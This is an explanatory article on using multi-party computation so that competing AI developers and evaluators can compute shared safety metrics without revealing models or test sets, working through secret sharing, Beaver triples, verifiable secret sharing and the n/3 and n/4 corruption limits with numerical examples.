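# Joint evaluation of proprietary AI models by multi-party computation: what the n/3 and n/4 corruption limits permit

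## Why would competing developers compute safety metrics together without showing each other their models?

Multi-party computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography in which several parties exchange messages to compute an agreed function of their private inputs and learn only the result. The computer scientist Andrew Yao posed the problem in 1982 with a story about two millionaires who want to learn which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Organisations now use MPC on real data. In 2017, for example, the Boston Women's Workforce Council used it to compute pay statistics for 166,705 employees of 114 companies that would not hand over their raw figures.

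AI developers face a similar obstacle when they want to compare the safety of their models. A safety metric is a number, such as the share of prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer. Comparing this number across companies requires running the same kind of test on every model, but the companies do not share their models and the owners of good test sets do not share their questions. In principle, MPC could produce the comparison without revealing the models or the questions, if enough participants follow the protocol. The number required depends partly on the network that carries their messages.

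### What developers and evaluators keep from each other

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this conflict a mutual privacy problem. In their definition, a model owner M has a private set Pₘ of things it wants to keep from the evaluator E, and a required set Rₘ of things it needs from E. The evaluator has corresponding sets Pₑ and Rₑ. There is a privacy problem if Pₘ ∩ Rₑ is not empty, because the evaluator then needs something the owner wants to hide. The problem is mutual if Pₑ ∩ Rₘ is also not empty. The sets can contain models, datasets and know-how, as well as assurances, such as evidence that the model under test is the one on sale.

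The owner's most valuable secret is usually the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, because anyone who copies them has the model. Owners also guard the architecture, the training methods, the training data and the details of their safeguards, since a rival could imitate any of these and an attacker could use the safeguard details to get around the safeguards. Evaluators often want more than the model's answers. They may need a version without safeguards, to see what the model can do at worst, or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, which make a small test statistically more informative.

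Evaluators keep their test questions secret because a test loses its value once a model has trained on them. Models often do train on test questions, sometimes by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. Some test sets also contain dangerous material, for instance on cyberattacks. Scoring methods can be secret too, because a developer who knows the method can tune a model to the score. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised the official test from details like steering wheel position and changed the engine's behaviour. An AI developer would have little need for such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

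Most outside evaluators reach a proprietary model through an interface that its owner runs, so the owner can read every question. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no records, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark dealt with this by testing OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and holding back the fully private one. An evaluator could keep the questions private by running the test on its own computers with a copy of the weights, but this would expose the model. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights unencrypted to protect a benchmark.

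The remaining option is a trusted outsider who sees everything and reports only the score. Bucknall and colleagues note that this needs no new technology. However, owners must give up some control, and both sides must believe that the intermediary is competent and unbiased. Recent pilots have used a secure enclave as the intermediary. An enclave is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory and can prove which software it runs.

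The difficulty grows with several competing developers, because each may own both a model and a private test set. Six developers form 15 pairs, and either member of a pair may have something to hide from the other. A single intermediary would hold valuable secrets from all six, making it an attractive target for theft and hard for everyone to agree on.

### Why rivals are wary of exchanging figures

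Competitors also have a legal reason to be cautious about sharing models. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) explains that rivals who share sensitive information, such as release dates or pricing plans, can make collusion easier even without a formal agreement. A competitor with access to an unreleased model might be able to infer some of this information. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most joint safety work, because they would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition, but that uncertainty alone can deter companies. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models in 2025, they used only models already public.

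The worry has since become more concrete. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that paying subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging that they unlawfully agreed to slow down AI development. The suit is not about shared testing, but it gives company lawyers another reason to be wary of meetings between rivals. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for safety cooperation, though many would welcome guidance from the enforcement agencies. A protocol that releases one agreed statistic would at least keep each company's own figures from its rivals, but lawyers would still have to consider whether the statistic itself is harmless.

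### A trusted party that does not exist

Cryptographers define MPC by comparison with an imaginary, incorruptible outsider. Each party privately sends its input to this outsider, which computes the agreed function, returns the result and reveals nothing else. In a real protocol, the parties have only the messages they send one another. The protocol is secure if an adversary can do no more harm than it could if the outsider existed.

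More formally, for every adversary who attacks the real protocol, there must be an adversary in the imaginary setting who achieves the same effect, both in what the adversary learns and in what the honest parties receive. An adversary in the imaginary setting can do very little beyond choosing the inputs of the parties it controls, so the same is true of an adversary who attacks a secure protocol in reality.

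An invented example makes this easier to follow. Six developers, A to F, have each put 1,000 prompts to their own model and counted the harmful responses:

| Developer | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses per 1,000 prompts | 12 | 7 | 20 | 5 | 9 | 13 |

The developers want to know their average without revealing who scored what. A trusted party would add the six counts, get 66, and return the average, 11.

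Six is a realistic size for such a group. Reuters reported in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post) that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The joint computation is hypothetical, because the published commitments include auditors, internal teams, control standards and board reviews, but not MPC.

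The comparison with a trusted party includes several guarantees. Privacy means the parties learn nothing beyond the result and what follows from it. Developer D, with a count of 5, learns that the average is 11 and can work out that the other five counts add to 61, but does not learn that C's count was 20. Correctness means no corrupt developer can make the others accept an average of 8 when the inputs give 11. A developer can still enter a false count, just as it could lie to a trusted party.

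Neither guarantee ensures that anyone receives a result. The protocol must also provide guaranteed output delivery to ensure this, which means that the honest parties get the correct result whatever the corrupt parties do. Many protocols offer only security with abort, where corrupt parties cannot falsify the result but can stop the computation, possibly after seeing the result. The difference matters in a safety comparison because the developer with the worst count has the strongest motive to stop the computation.

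Instead of counts, one party could in theory enter its model's weights and another its test questions, and the protocol could run the whole test. This is possible because MPC can compute any function that the parties can write as a circuit of additions and multiplications. Running a large model this way takes far more computation than averaging six numbers.

### Corrupt parties, slow networks and strong adversaries

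Cryptographers describe what an MPC protocol can withstand using n, the number of parties running it, and t, the largest number of corrupt parties it is designed to tolerate. A corrupt party is one that the adversary controls, such as a developer whose management has decided to cheat or an honest developer whose server an intruder has taken over. Cryptographers assume the worst case, in which a single adversary controls all the corrupt parties, so that they share what they know and coordinate what they do. The honest parties do not know in advance which of the others are corrupt.

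Passively corrupt parties follow the protocol but pool everything they see to try to work out someone's secret. Actively corrupt parties can deviate from the protocol in any way, such as by sending false messages or telling different things to different parties. A silently corrupt party only stops sending messages, as it would after a crash. Unless the text specifies otherwise, "corrupt" means actively corrupt, which includes the other two kinds.

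The network matters because a party has to decide how long to wait for a message. *Perfectly-Secure Synchronous MPC with Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees* (Appan, Chandramouli and Choudhury, 2022) describes the two standard models. In a synchronous network, every message between honest parties arrives within a known time. If developer B expects a message from developer C and it does not arrive in time, B knows that C is corrupt. In an asynchronous network, every message between honest parties arrives eventually, but there is no limit on the delay, and the adversary may choose the order of arrival. If C's message has not arrived, B cannot tell whether C failed to send it or the network delayed it.

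The synchronous model is simpler, but Appan and colleagues observe that strict deadlines are hard to guarantee on a network like the Internet. A longer deadline reduces the risk of mistaking a slow party for a corrupt one, but it also slows the protocol, whose running time depends on the deadline even when messages arrive much sooner.

The last choice is how much computing power to assume the adversary has. Computational security, as with most everyday encryption, holds only if the adversary cannot solve certain hard mathematical problems. Information-theoretic security holds even if the adversary has unlimited computing power. It is called perfect if the real run matches the imaginary one exactly, and statistical if the parties accept a negligible probability of failure, which they can make as small as they like.

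Information-theoretic security appeals to a developer with valuable secrets because it does not expire. A rival that stores its share of the messages today cannot extract the inputs in ten years with a faster computer or a better algorithm. Officials and companies addressed recent cryptographic discoveries by AI companies at the same December meeting, where they repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post.

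### The two limits

For perfect security with guaranteed output delivery against active corruption, the limits are as follows:

- In a synchronous network, a protocol exists for every function if and only if t < n/3.
- In an asynchronous network, a protocol exists for every function if and only if t < n/4.

Both results assume that every pair of parties has a private channel on which neither can be impersonated. In an asynchronous network, the computation may have to leave out the inputs of up to t parties, because the others can't wait indefinitely for the slowest. The number of corrupt parties must be strictly less than n/3 in a synchronous network and n/4 in an asynchronous one, so rounding matters for small groups. Appan and colleagues give the example of eight parties, who can tolerate two corrupt members in a synchronous network and one in an asynchronous network. The six developers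 can tolerate one in either.

The n/4 limit applies only to perfect security. If the parties accept a negligible chance of error, they can tolerate any number of corrupt members below n/3 in an asynchronous network as well, according to Appan and Chandramouli (2022), in *Revisiting the Efficiency of Asynchronous Multi Party Computation Against General Adversaries*.

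## How can developers compute on numbers that none of them can read?

The protocols behind the n/3 and n/4 limits start the same way. Each party splits its input into pieces and gives one piece to every party. The parties then calculate with the pieces instead of the inputs, and at the end they combine only the pieces of the result.

We start with passive corruption, where every party follows the protocol but some may pool what they see, because the method is easiest to follow in that case. If parties may also send false pieces, the protocol needs further safeguards, which lower the number of corrupt parties the group can tolerate.

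### Splitting a number into shares

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, wanted a safe way to store cryptographic keys. A single copy is easy to lose, and each extra copy gives a thief another chance. The paper opens with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method, now called secret sharing, gives each scientist a single number instead.

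It relies on a fact about polynomials. Two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general t+1 points determine a polynomial of degree t. To share a secret s, its owner picks t random coefficients and forms the polynomial

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜxᵗ.

The first party receives f(1) as its share, the second receives f(2), and so on. Any t+1 parties can pool their shares to work out the polynomial and recover the secret, which is its constant term, f(0).

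The parties do all arithmetic modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Modulo 101, for example, 122 becomes 21. Division still works. Dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 34, because 3 × 34 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1. The prime has to be larger than the number of parties and any value they want to represent. The small counts in the example below fit under 101, but four developers with counts of up to 1,000 each would need a prime above 4,000 to represent their total.

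In the earlier example, the first four developers' models gave 12, 7, 20 and 5 harmful responses. If these developers choose t = 1, each polynomial is a straight line with a random slope. Each row below shows one developer's line and the shares computed from it, including the one the developer keeps.

| Secret line | Share for A (x = 1) | Share for B (x = 2) | Share for C (x = 3) | Share for D (x = 4) |
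|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12 + 3x | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| B: 7 + 10x | 17 | 27 | 37 | 47 |
| C: 20 + 5x | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| D: 5 + 8x | 13 | 21 | 29 | 37 |

Developer C receives 21 from A but cannot work out A's count without knowing the slope of A's line. If the count were 0, the line would be 7x, which equals 21 at x = 3. If the count were 50, the line would be 50 + 24x, which equals 122 at x = 3, or 21 modulo 101. For each of the 101 possible counts, exactly one line fits C's share. A chose the slope at random, so all these lines are equally likely, and C learns nothing about A's count from the share.

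The same argument works for any t. Given t shares and any guess at the secret, exactly one polynomial of degree at most t fits them all. No amount of computing power can recover the secret from t shares, because they do not contain enough information to determine it. Ordinary whole numbers would not give this protection, because C would know that 21 equals the count plus three times a whole number and could conclude that the count is a multiple of 3.

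One more share removes the protection. If C and D pool their shares of A's count, 21 and 24, they see that the line rises by 3 at each step and trace it back to 12. The developers must therefore choose t before they start, based on how many of them might collude.

### Adding without exchanging messages

To add their counts, the developers each add the shares they hold, modulo 101. A adds the numbers in its column, 15 + 17 + 25 + 13, and gets 70. B gets 96, C gets 21 (from 122), and D gets 47 (from 148).

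These four results lie on the line 44 + 26x, the sum of the four secret lines. Its constant term is the sum of the four counts. Once the developers reveal their results, any two results are enough to find that term. For example, A's and B's results differ by 26, and 70 − 26 = 44. Dividing by four gives an average of 11.

Revealing the whole line is harmless. Its slope, 26, is the sum of four random slopes, so it is also random and unrelated to the counts. D can subtract its own line and find that the other three lines add up to 39 + 18x, but D could already subtract its own count from the total to find that the other three counts add up to 39.

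To multiply a shared number by a public constant, each party multiplies its own share by that constant. The developers could use this to weight some models more heavily in the average, provided the weights are public. The parties can perform any combination of additions and multiplications by public constants without exchanging messages between the initial sharing and the final reveal.

### Multiplying two secrets

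Many calculations also multiply one secret by another. For example, if one company supplies a model's weights and another supplies a test question in numerical form, running the model means multiplying the first company's numbers by the second's. The counts of A and B, 12 and 7, can illustrate the procedure, although their product is not a useful safety metric.

Each developer again starts with its own shares. A multiplies 15 by 17 and gets 255, which is 53 modulo 101. The others get 82, 70 and 17 in the same way. These numbers lie on the product of the two secret lines:

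(12 + 3x)(7 + 10x) = 84 + 40x + 30x² (modulo 101).

The constant term is 84, as it should be, but the polynomial now has degree 2, so the developers need three shares to find the result instead of two. Multiplying by a third shared count would raise the degree to 3, and they would need all four shares. A fourth count would raise it to 4, requiring five shares, one more than there are developers. The developers therefore have to bring the degree back down to t during a long calculation.

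Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988), in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, point out the less obvious problem that the new polynomial is not random, because it is the product of two polynomials of lower degree. Suppose the developers revealed 53, 82, 70 and 17 to learn only the product. Developer C could reconstruct the polynomial and split it into two lines. C could then use its own shares, 21 and 37, to narrow the counts of A and B to two possibilities: 12 and 7, or 34 and 50. The product alone would have left 100 possible pairs.

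### Bringing the degree back down

Ben-Or and colleagues solve both problems by having each party secret-share its own share. The textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, by Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, presents a simple version of this step.

It uses the fact that the constant term of a polynomial is a weighted sum of its values, with weights that depend only on which points are used. For a polynomial of degree 2 and the points 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 3, −3 and 1. In the example,

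3 × 53 − 3 × 82 + 70 = −17, which is 84 modulo 101.

The developers could compute this sum if A, B and C announced their numbers, but this would cause the leak described above. They can compute it privately instead, since it involves only additions and multiplications by public constants. A treats 53 as a new secret and shares it with a fresh random line. B does the same with 82, and C with 70. Each developer then applies the weights 3, −3 and 1 to the three new shares it has received:

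| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Held by D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shares 53 with 53 + 20x | 73 | 93 | 12 | 32 |
| B shares 82 with 82 + 9x | 91 | 100 | 8 | 17 |
| C shares 70 with 70 + 31x | 0 | 31 | 62 | 93 |
| Weighted sum | 47 | 10 | 74 | 37 |

The numbers in the last row lie on the line 84 + 64x. The developers now hold shares of 84 on a polynomial of degree 1, so they can keep calculating with it as they did with the original counts. The slope combines the random slopes that A, B and C chose, which removes the structure in the product that could leak information. Nobody has seen 84 or any number that would let them work it out.

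The original 1988 procedure is slightly different. The parties first add random polynomials of degree 2t whose constant terms are zero, which hides the structure without changing the secret. They then cut off every term above xᵗ. Asharov (2014) explains in *Foundations of Secure Computation* that nobody has to know the polynomial to do this, because a fixed table of public constants converts the old shares directly into shares of the shortened polynomial. The conversion is again a set of weighted sums, which the parties can compute by sharing their shares.

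Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård independently reached nearly the same results in *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols* (1988), using different techniques and allowing a tiny probability of error. Ben-Or and colleagues published their work only as an extended abstract. Nobody published a complete proof that their protocol is secure until 2011, when Asharov and Lindell did so in *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation*.

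### Preparing the multiplications in advance

Resharing happens during the calculation, while the parties are waiting for the result. *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization* (Beaver, 1992) introduced a way to do most of this work before anyone supplies an input.

The parties first prepare shares of three numbers that nobody knows, u, v and w, where u and v are random and w = uv. To produce u, each party shares a random number of its own, and the parties add the shares. They produce v in the same way, and can use the resharing method above to multiply u and v into w. The three shared numbers are now known as a Beaver triple.

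Suppose the parties later want to multiply two shared secrets, p and q. They compute shares of d = p − u and e = q − v, which takes no messages, and then reveal d and e to everyone. This is safe because u and v are random and unknown, so d and e are random too. The product follows from a little algebra:

pq = (d + u)(e + v) = de + dv + eu + w.

Since d and e are now public, the right-hand side contains only additions and multiplications by known constants. Each party can therefore compute its share of pq alone. If p = 12, q = 7, u = 2 and v = 3, then w = 6, and the parties reveal d = 10 and e = 4. The four terms are 40, 30, 8 and 6, which add up to 84.

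Each triple can be used safely only once. If the parties used the same u to hide another secret p′, anyone could subtract the two revealed values and learn p − p′. The parties therefore need one triple for each multiplication, but they can prepare the triples without knowing the inputs. A group of developers could prepare triples overnight and use them when the test results are ready.

In plain resharing, a party sends a different secret number to each of the others for every multiplication. With a triple, it announces its shares of d and e, which need not be secret. Triples can also reduce the number of rounds, where a round is one simultaneous exchange of messages among all parties. Let S be the number of rounds needed to share an input, M the number needed for a full multiplication, and D the number of multiplications that must be done in sequence because each needs the previous result.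 Beaver calculates that the total falls from S + DM + 1 to S + M + D. If S = 2, M = 5 and D = 100, the total falls from 503 rounds to 107. Resharing takes only one round when everyone follows the protocol, so the saving matters mainly for protocols that guard against cheating, where a multiplication takes several rounds.

Triples are now the standard technique for multiplication, according to *SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MPC protocols. *TurboPack* (Escudero, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reduces the traffic that remains after the preparation to 12 numbers in total per multiplication, however many parties take part, if the parties know during the preparation which function they will compute. The best earlier protocol needed 1.5n numbers for n parties, so *TurboPack* sends fewer only when there are more than eight parties. With six developers, the earlier protocol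 would send 9.

### From two operations to any function

Addition and multiplication are enough for any computation that a digital computer can perform. Such a computer works on bits, each of which is 0 or 1, and combines them with a few simple logical operations. Each of these has an arithmetic equivalent:

- "Not a" is 1 − a.
- "a and b" is ab.
- "a or b" is a + b − ab.

The parties write the function they want to compute as a circuit, a list of arithmetic operations that each use inputs or earlier results. They work through the list, holding shares of every intermediate value and revealing only the final result. They cannot use a secret to decide whether to skip a step, because the choice would reveal information about the secret. Where an ordinary program would use a secret to choose between two branches, the parties have to compute both and select the right result arithmetically.

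Suppose developers A and B want to know only whether A's model gave more harmful responses than B's. They share their counts bit by bit, using ten bits each, which is enough for any count up to 1,000. For a single pair of bits, a and b, A's is greater exactly when a(1 − b) = 1. For longer numbers, the parties start with the lowest bits and move up, updating the answer at each pair of bits:

new answer = a(1 − b) + (1 − a − b + 2ab) × previous answer.

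The expression in the second pair of brackets is 1 when the bits are equal and 0 when they differ, so the earlier answer is kept only if the higher bits are equal. The parties need the product ab for each of the ten pairs and one more multiplication for every pair after the first, which makes 19 in total. They can compute the ten products at the same time, but they have to do the other nine multiplications one after another, so the comparison takes ten rounds of multiplication. Adding the two counts would have taken no multiplications.

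Estimates of the resources MPC needs therefore focus on multiplications of one secret by another. Their total number determines most of the traffic, and the longest chain of them determines how often the parties have to wait for one another. Neural networks are demanding to run under MPC because they need so many multiplications. Efficiency also depends on how the parties represent their numbers. De Viti and colleagues note that comparisons are usually more efficient on bits, and sums and products on larger numbers, so some protocols switch between the two during a calculation.

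The number of parties also affects how much work the protocol takes. De Viti and colleagues find that widely used software is mature mainly for two or three parties, and they recommend the smallest group that provides enough protection. Six developers could send shares of their inputs to three operators instead of all running the protocol themselves, but n would then be three, and the developers would have to trust that no more than t of the operators collude.

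### Why fewer than half may collude

Multiplication limits t. The product of two shared secrets lies on a polynomial of degree 2t, and the parties need 2t+1 shares to determine it. They have only n shares, so 2t+1 can be at most n, and t must be less than n/2. Four developers can tolerate one passively corrupt member, and six can tolerate two.

A better way of multiplying would not raise this limit, because Ben-Or and colleagues prove that some functions have no protocol with information-theoretic security once half the parties may be corrupt. Their example is the logical "or" of two bits. Two developers would compute this function if they wanted to know only whether at least one of their models failed a test, with each developer holding a 1 for a failure and a 0 for a pass.

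A developer whose model failed already knows that the answer is yes, so it must learn nothing about the other model from the protocol. Any given record of the messages must therefore be as likely on inputs (1,0) as on (1,1). By the same reasoning for the other developer, it must also be as likely on (0,1) as on (1,1).

Now take any one record that can occur in these cases. Each developer chooses its messages using only its own bit, its own random choices and the messages so far. The probability of the record is therefore a factor F that depends on the first developer's bit, multiplied by a factor G that depends on the second's. Privacy requires that

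F(1)G(0) = F(1)G(1) = F(0)G(1).

Since these products are not zero, G(0) = G(1) and F(0) = F(1). The record is then just as likely when both bits are 0, where the answer should be no. The developers would see the same messages as when the answer is yes, so no protocol can be both private and correct here.

The result extends to larger groups. If six parties could compute every function privately with three of them corrupt, two developers could each simulate three parties and privately compute the "or" of their bits, which is impossible. The proof relies on the developers being able to extract any information the messages contain, so it does not apply to computational security.

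The limit does not apply to sums, because they involve no multiplication of secrets. Asharov shows that passively corrupt parties learn nothing beyond the result of such a calculation for any t below n. Six developers who want only their average could therefore choose t = 5, so that even four colluding members would learn only the sum of the other two counts. But recovering the total would then take all six shares, so one developer that stopped responding could prevent everyone from learning the result.

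## Why must fewer than a third be corrupt when messages arrive on time?

In the example with four developers, the shares of the total were 70, 96, 21 and 47, which lie on the line 44 + 26x (modulo 101, as in all the arithmetic below). Suppose developer C is corrupt and announces 60 instead of 21. The other three points still lie on 44 + 26x, and no other line passes through more than two of the four. If at most one share is false, the true line must pass through at least three points, so the developers can recover the total of 44 and tell that C's share is false.

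Three developers could not do this. If only A, B and C held shares and announced 70, 96 and 60, each pair would give a different total: 44 for A and B, 75 for A and C, and 67 for B and C. The developers would know that one share was false but could not tell which.

The same counting works for a polynomial of any degree d. The true polynomial fits at least n − t of the shares. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a wrong one fits at most d of the honest shares and the t false ones. The true polynomial is certain to fit more shares than any other if n − t is greater than d + t, or

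n ≥ d + 2t + 1.

With one share fewer, the corrupt parties can produce a tie. Secret sharing uses polynomials of degree t, so d = t and the condition becomes n ≥ 3t + 1, or t < n/3. Chandramouli, Choudhury and Patra (2021), in *A Survey on Perfectly-Secure Verifiable Secret-Sharing*, take this condition from the theory of error-correcting codes. That theory also provides fast ways to find the right polynomial without trying every combination of shares.

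### Binding a dealer to one value

Error correction works only if the honest parties' shares all lie on the same polynomial. If the dealer (the party that shares the secret) is corrupt, it can hand out shares that do not.

For example, A could send D 34 instead of 24 as D's share of A's count. D's share of the total would then be 57 instead of 47. At the end, A waits until B, C and D have announced 96, 21 and 57. If A then announces 70, three of the points lie on 44 + 26x and the total is 44. If A announces 65, three of them lie on 34 + 31x and the total is 34. A can therefore choose between a count of 12 and a count of 2 after seeing the other shares. If it chooses 12, D appears to have lied even though it was honest.

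Verifiable secret sharing prevents this. Chandramouli and colleagues define it by three properties. First, an honest dealer's secret stays hidden until the parties reveal it. Second, the parties then recover that secret correctly. Third, even a corrupt dealer commits to a single value during the sharing, and the honest parties later recover that value whatever the corrupt parties do.

Ben-Or and colleagues achieve this with a polynomial in two variables. To share the count of 12, A could choose

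F(x, y) = 12 + 5x + 3y + 2xy,

where all the coefficients except 12 are random. Setting x = 0 gives 12 + 3y, the line that A used before. The values of F form a grid:

| | Share (x = 0) | Column A (x = 1) | Column B (x = 2) | Column C (x = 3) | Column D (x = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A (y = 1) | 15 | 22 | 29 | 36 | 43 |
| Row B (y = 2) | 18 | 27 | 36 | 45 | 54 |
| Row C (y = 3) | 21 | 32 | 43 | 54 | 65 |
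| Row D (y = 4) | 24 | 37 | 50 | 63 | 76 |

A sends each developer the formulas for its row and column. B, for instance, receives 18 + 9x and 22 + 7y. Every pair of developers has two cells in common. B's row crosses C's column at 45, and C's row crosses B's column at 43. B and C send each other these values and check that they match. If A is honest, neither learns anything new from this exchange.

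If A wants D to hold the share 34, it has to send D a row that starts at 34. Two different lines meet at most once, so the false row can agree with the true one in B's column or in C's, but not in both. For example, the row 34 + 8x has the correct value of 50 in B's column, but it has 58 in C's column, where C has 63.

This mismatch shows that A, C or D is corrupt, but not which of them. The parties settle such disputes over a broadcast channel, which delivers the same message to everyone. In the version that Chandramouli and colleagues describe, they do so as follows:

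1. Each party announces which other parties sent it values that clash with its own.
2. The dealer announces the correct value for every clash.
3. A party accuses the dealer if it clashed with more than t others or if the dealer's announcements contradict its own row or column.
4. The dealer publishes the whole row and column of every accuser. Any other party that finds a contradiction with its own row or column then also accuses the dealer.
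5. If more than t parties have accused the dealer, everyone discards its input and uses a default value, such as 0. Otherwise the accusers adopt the rows and columns that the dealer published.

This procedure is safe for an honest dealer. Only corrupt parties accuse such a dealer, so it faces at most t accusations, and it publishes only what the corrupt parties already knew.

If a corrupt dealer is not disqualified, at least n − t parties have not accused it. Since n is at least 3t + 1, these include at least t + 1 honest parties. Their rows and columns all match, and t + 1 matching rows determine a single two-variable polynomial. Any row that the dealer published must fit the same polynomial, so all the honest parties hold shares of one value.

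The extra data do not reveal the secret. In the example, a single corrupt developer learns three independent facts about a polynomial with four unknown coefficients, and the missing fourth fact is enough to hide the count. In general, t parties learn at most t² + 2t of the (t + 1)² values that determine the polynomial, so they always lack at least one.

Chaum and colleagues check the dealer with coin flips instead. The dealer shares a second, random secret, and another party flips a coin to decide whether the dealer must reveal that secret or its sum with the first. Repeating this makes successful cheating as unlikely as the parties wish but never impossible, so the method gives statistical rather than perfect security.

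Neither method ensures that the shared value is a valid input. Ben-Or and colleagues give the example of a vote, which has to be 0 or 1, and leave this check to the later computation. Developers who share their counts bit by bit could compute b(1 − b) for each bit b and reveal the result, which is 0 only if b is 0 or 1.

### Multiplying when some parties lie

The parties can compute a sum using only verifiable sharing and error correction. Multiplication is harder because each party has to share the product of its own two shares, and a corrupt party may share a different number. In the earlier multiplication of 12 by 7, the developers' products were 53, 82, 70 and 17. If C shares 71 instead of 70, the others have to find the false value without seeing the true ones.

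Ben-Or and colleagues do this with weighted sums that equal 0 whenever the values lie on a polynomial of the right degree. The method is easiest to follow for values on a line, such as 15, 18, 21 and 24. There are two sums to check:

- first − 2 × second + third = 0
- second − 2 × third + fourth = 0

If C shares 22 instead of 21, the sums come to 1 and −2. An error in A's value would leave the second sum at 0, and an error in D's value would leave the first at 0. An error of e in B's value would make the sums −2e and e. So if only one value is wrong, it must be C's, and it must be 1 too high. The developers can compute both sums on shares and reveal only the results. These depend only on the errors, so they disclose nothing about the honest parties' values.

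Products lie on a parabola, and four points on a parabola provide only one such check:

first − 3 × second + 3 × third − fourth = 0.

With C's false 71, this sum is 3. It would also be 3 if A's value were 3 too high, B's 1 too low or D's 3 too low. A fifth developer would provide a second check, making it possible to tell whose value is false.

In general there are n − d − 1 independent checks, and the parties need 2t of them to locate t errors, which restates the earlier condition. For products, d = 2t, so n must be at least 4t + 1. When t is below n/4, the parties can therefore correct the products directly, and multiplication works much as it does when everyone is honest.

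When t is at least n/4 but below n/3, each party first shares its two factors separately. The factors lie on polynomials of degree t, so the group can find and correct false ones. The party then shares the product and has to prove that it multiplied correctly. Developer A's factors are 15 and 17. If A shares them with the lines 15 + 4x and 17 + 2x, the product of these lines is

53 + 98x + 8x².

A chooses the line 60 + 8x, shares it verifiably, and subtracts x(60 + 8x) from the product. The result is the line 53 + 38x, whose constant term is the correct product. Subtracting a multiple of x doesn't change the constant term, so A cannot use this step to alter the product. The others can compute their shares of the new line from the shares they already hold.

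A could still cheat by choosing a line that leaves an x² term. Different pairs of honest developers would then get different products. *Perfectly-Secure Multiplication for any t < n/3*, by Asharov, Lindell and Rabin, explains why the repair method from verifiable secret sharing does not help. It lets the dealer replace the shares of some honest parties, which could turn the correct product into a wrong one.

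Their solution is for A to share the final polynomial a second time, using verifiable secret sharing, which guarantees that it has degree t. Each party compares its new share with the one it computed and complains if they differ. The group then reconstructs all of the complaining party's relevant shares to determine whether A or the complainer cheated. Neither outcome leaks an honest party's secret. If no complaint proves true, the two polynomials agree at the points of at least 2t + 1 honest parties. Since neither has a degree above 2t, they must be identical.

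Ben-Or and colleagues' 1988 paper did not contain this step. Asharov and Lindell added it in their full proof and write that it seems necessary for this range of t. Protecting against lies takes much more data. Asharov calculates that the data per multiplication grows with n⁴ if everyone behaves and with n⁶ if someone cheats. In plain resharing it grows with n².

### Why no protocol can do better

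If the parties have only private channels, the limit holds because three parties, one of which may be corrupt, cannot reliably agree on what one of them said. Suppose A has to tell B and C whether its model passed a test. A tells C "pass", but B tells C that A said "fail".

If B is lying, A is honest and C has to accept "pass". If A is lying and really did tell B "fail", then B has heard "fail" from A and heard from C that A said "pass", so by the same reasoning B has to accept "fail". C cannot distinguish the two cases and accepts "pass" in both, so when A is the liar, the honest parties B and C disagree.

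More rounds of messages do not help, because a liar can keep sending whatever an honest party would have sent in the other case. Digital signatures would let B prove what A had said, but they are secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

The same is true of any group of 3t parties, because three parties could each simulate t members, as in the proof of the n/2 limit. An MPC protocol that can compute every function with guaranteed output delivery must be able to reach agreement, so Ben-Or and colleagues conclude that no such protocol exists when a third of the parties may be corrupt.

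A broadcast channel solves the agreement problem because B and C then hear the same thing from A. Ben-Or and colleagues note that the limit is still n/3. It remains because the protocol must provide both secrecy and zero error.

Suppose A has verifiably shared a bit with B and C. B must not be able to work out the bit alone, so anything B sees when the bit is 0, broadcasts included, B could also see when the bit is 1 and C holds different data. When the parties reveal the bit, B may find that A's data indicate 0 and C's indicate 1, and that both fit what B holds. The correct answer is 0 if C is lying, but 1 if A shared a 1 and is now lying to change it. B sees the same messages in both cases and must give the wrong answer in one of them.

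A corrupt C could do this only by luck, because its false data must fit data that B holds and C cannot see. Perfect security requires the chance of success to be zero. Protocols that allow a negligible chance of error can make success extremely unlikely, and with a broadcast channel they tolerate any t below n/2.

Chandramouli and colleagues credit the first formal proof of the one-third limit for verifiable secret sharing to Dolev, Dwork, Waarts and Yung, who considered a sender with n one-way channels to a receiver and an adversary who controls t of them. They showed that the sender can deliver a secret message without error only if n > 3t. A verifiable secret sharing protocol that worked with n ≤ 3t would contradict this result, because the sender could run all n parties itself and send each party's data over a separate channel.

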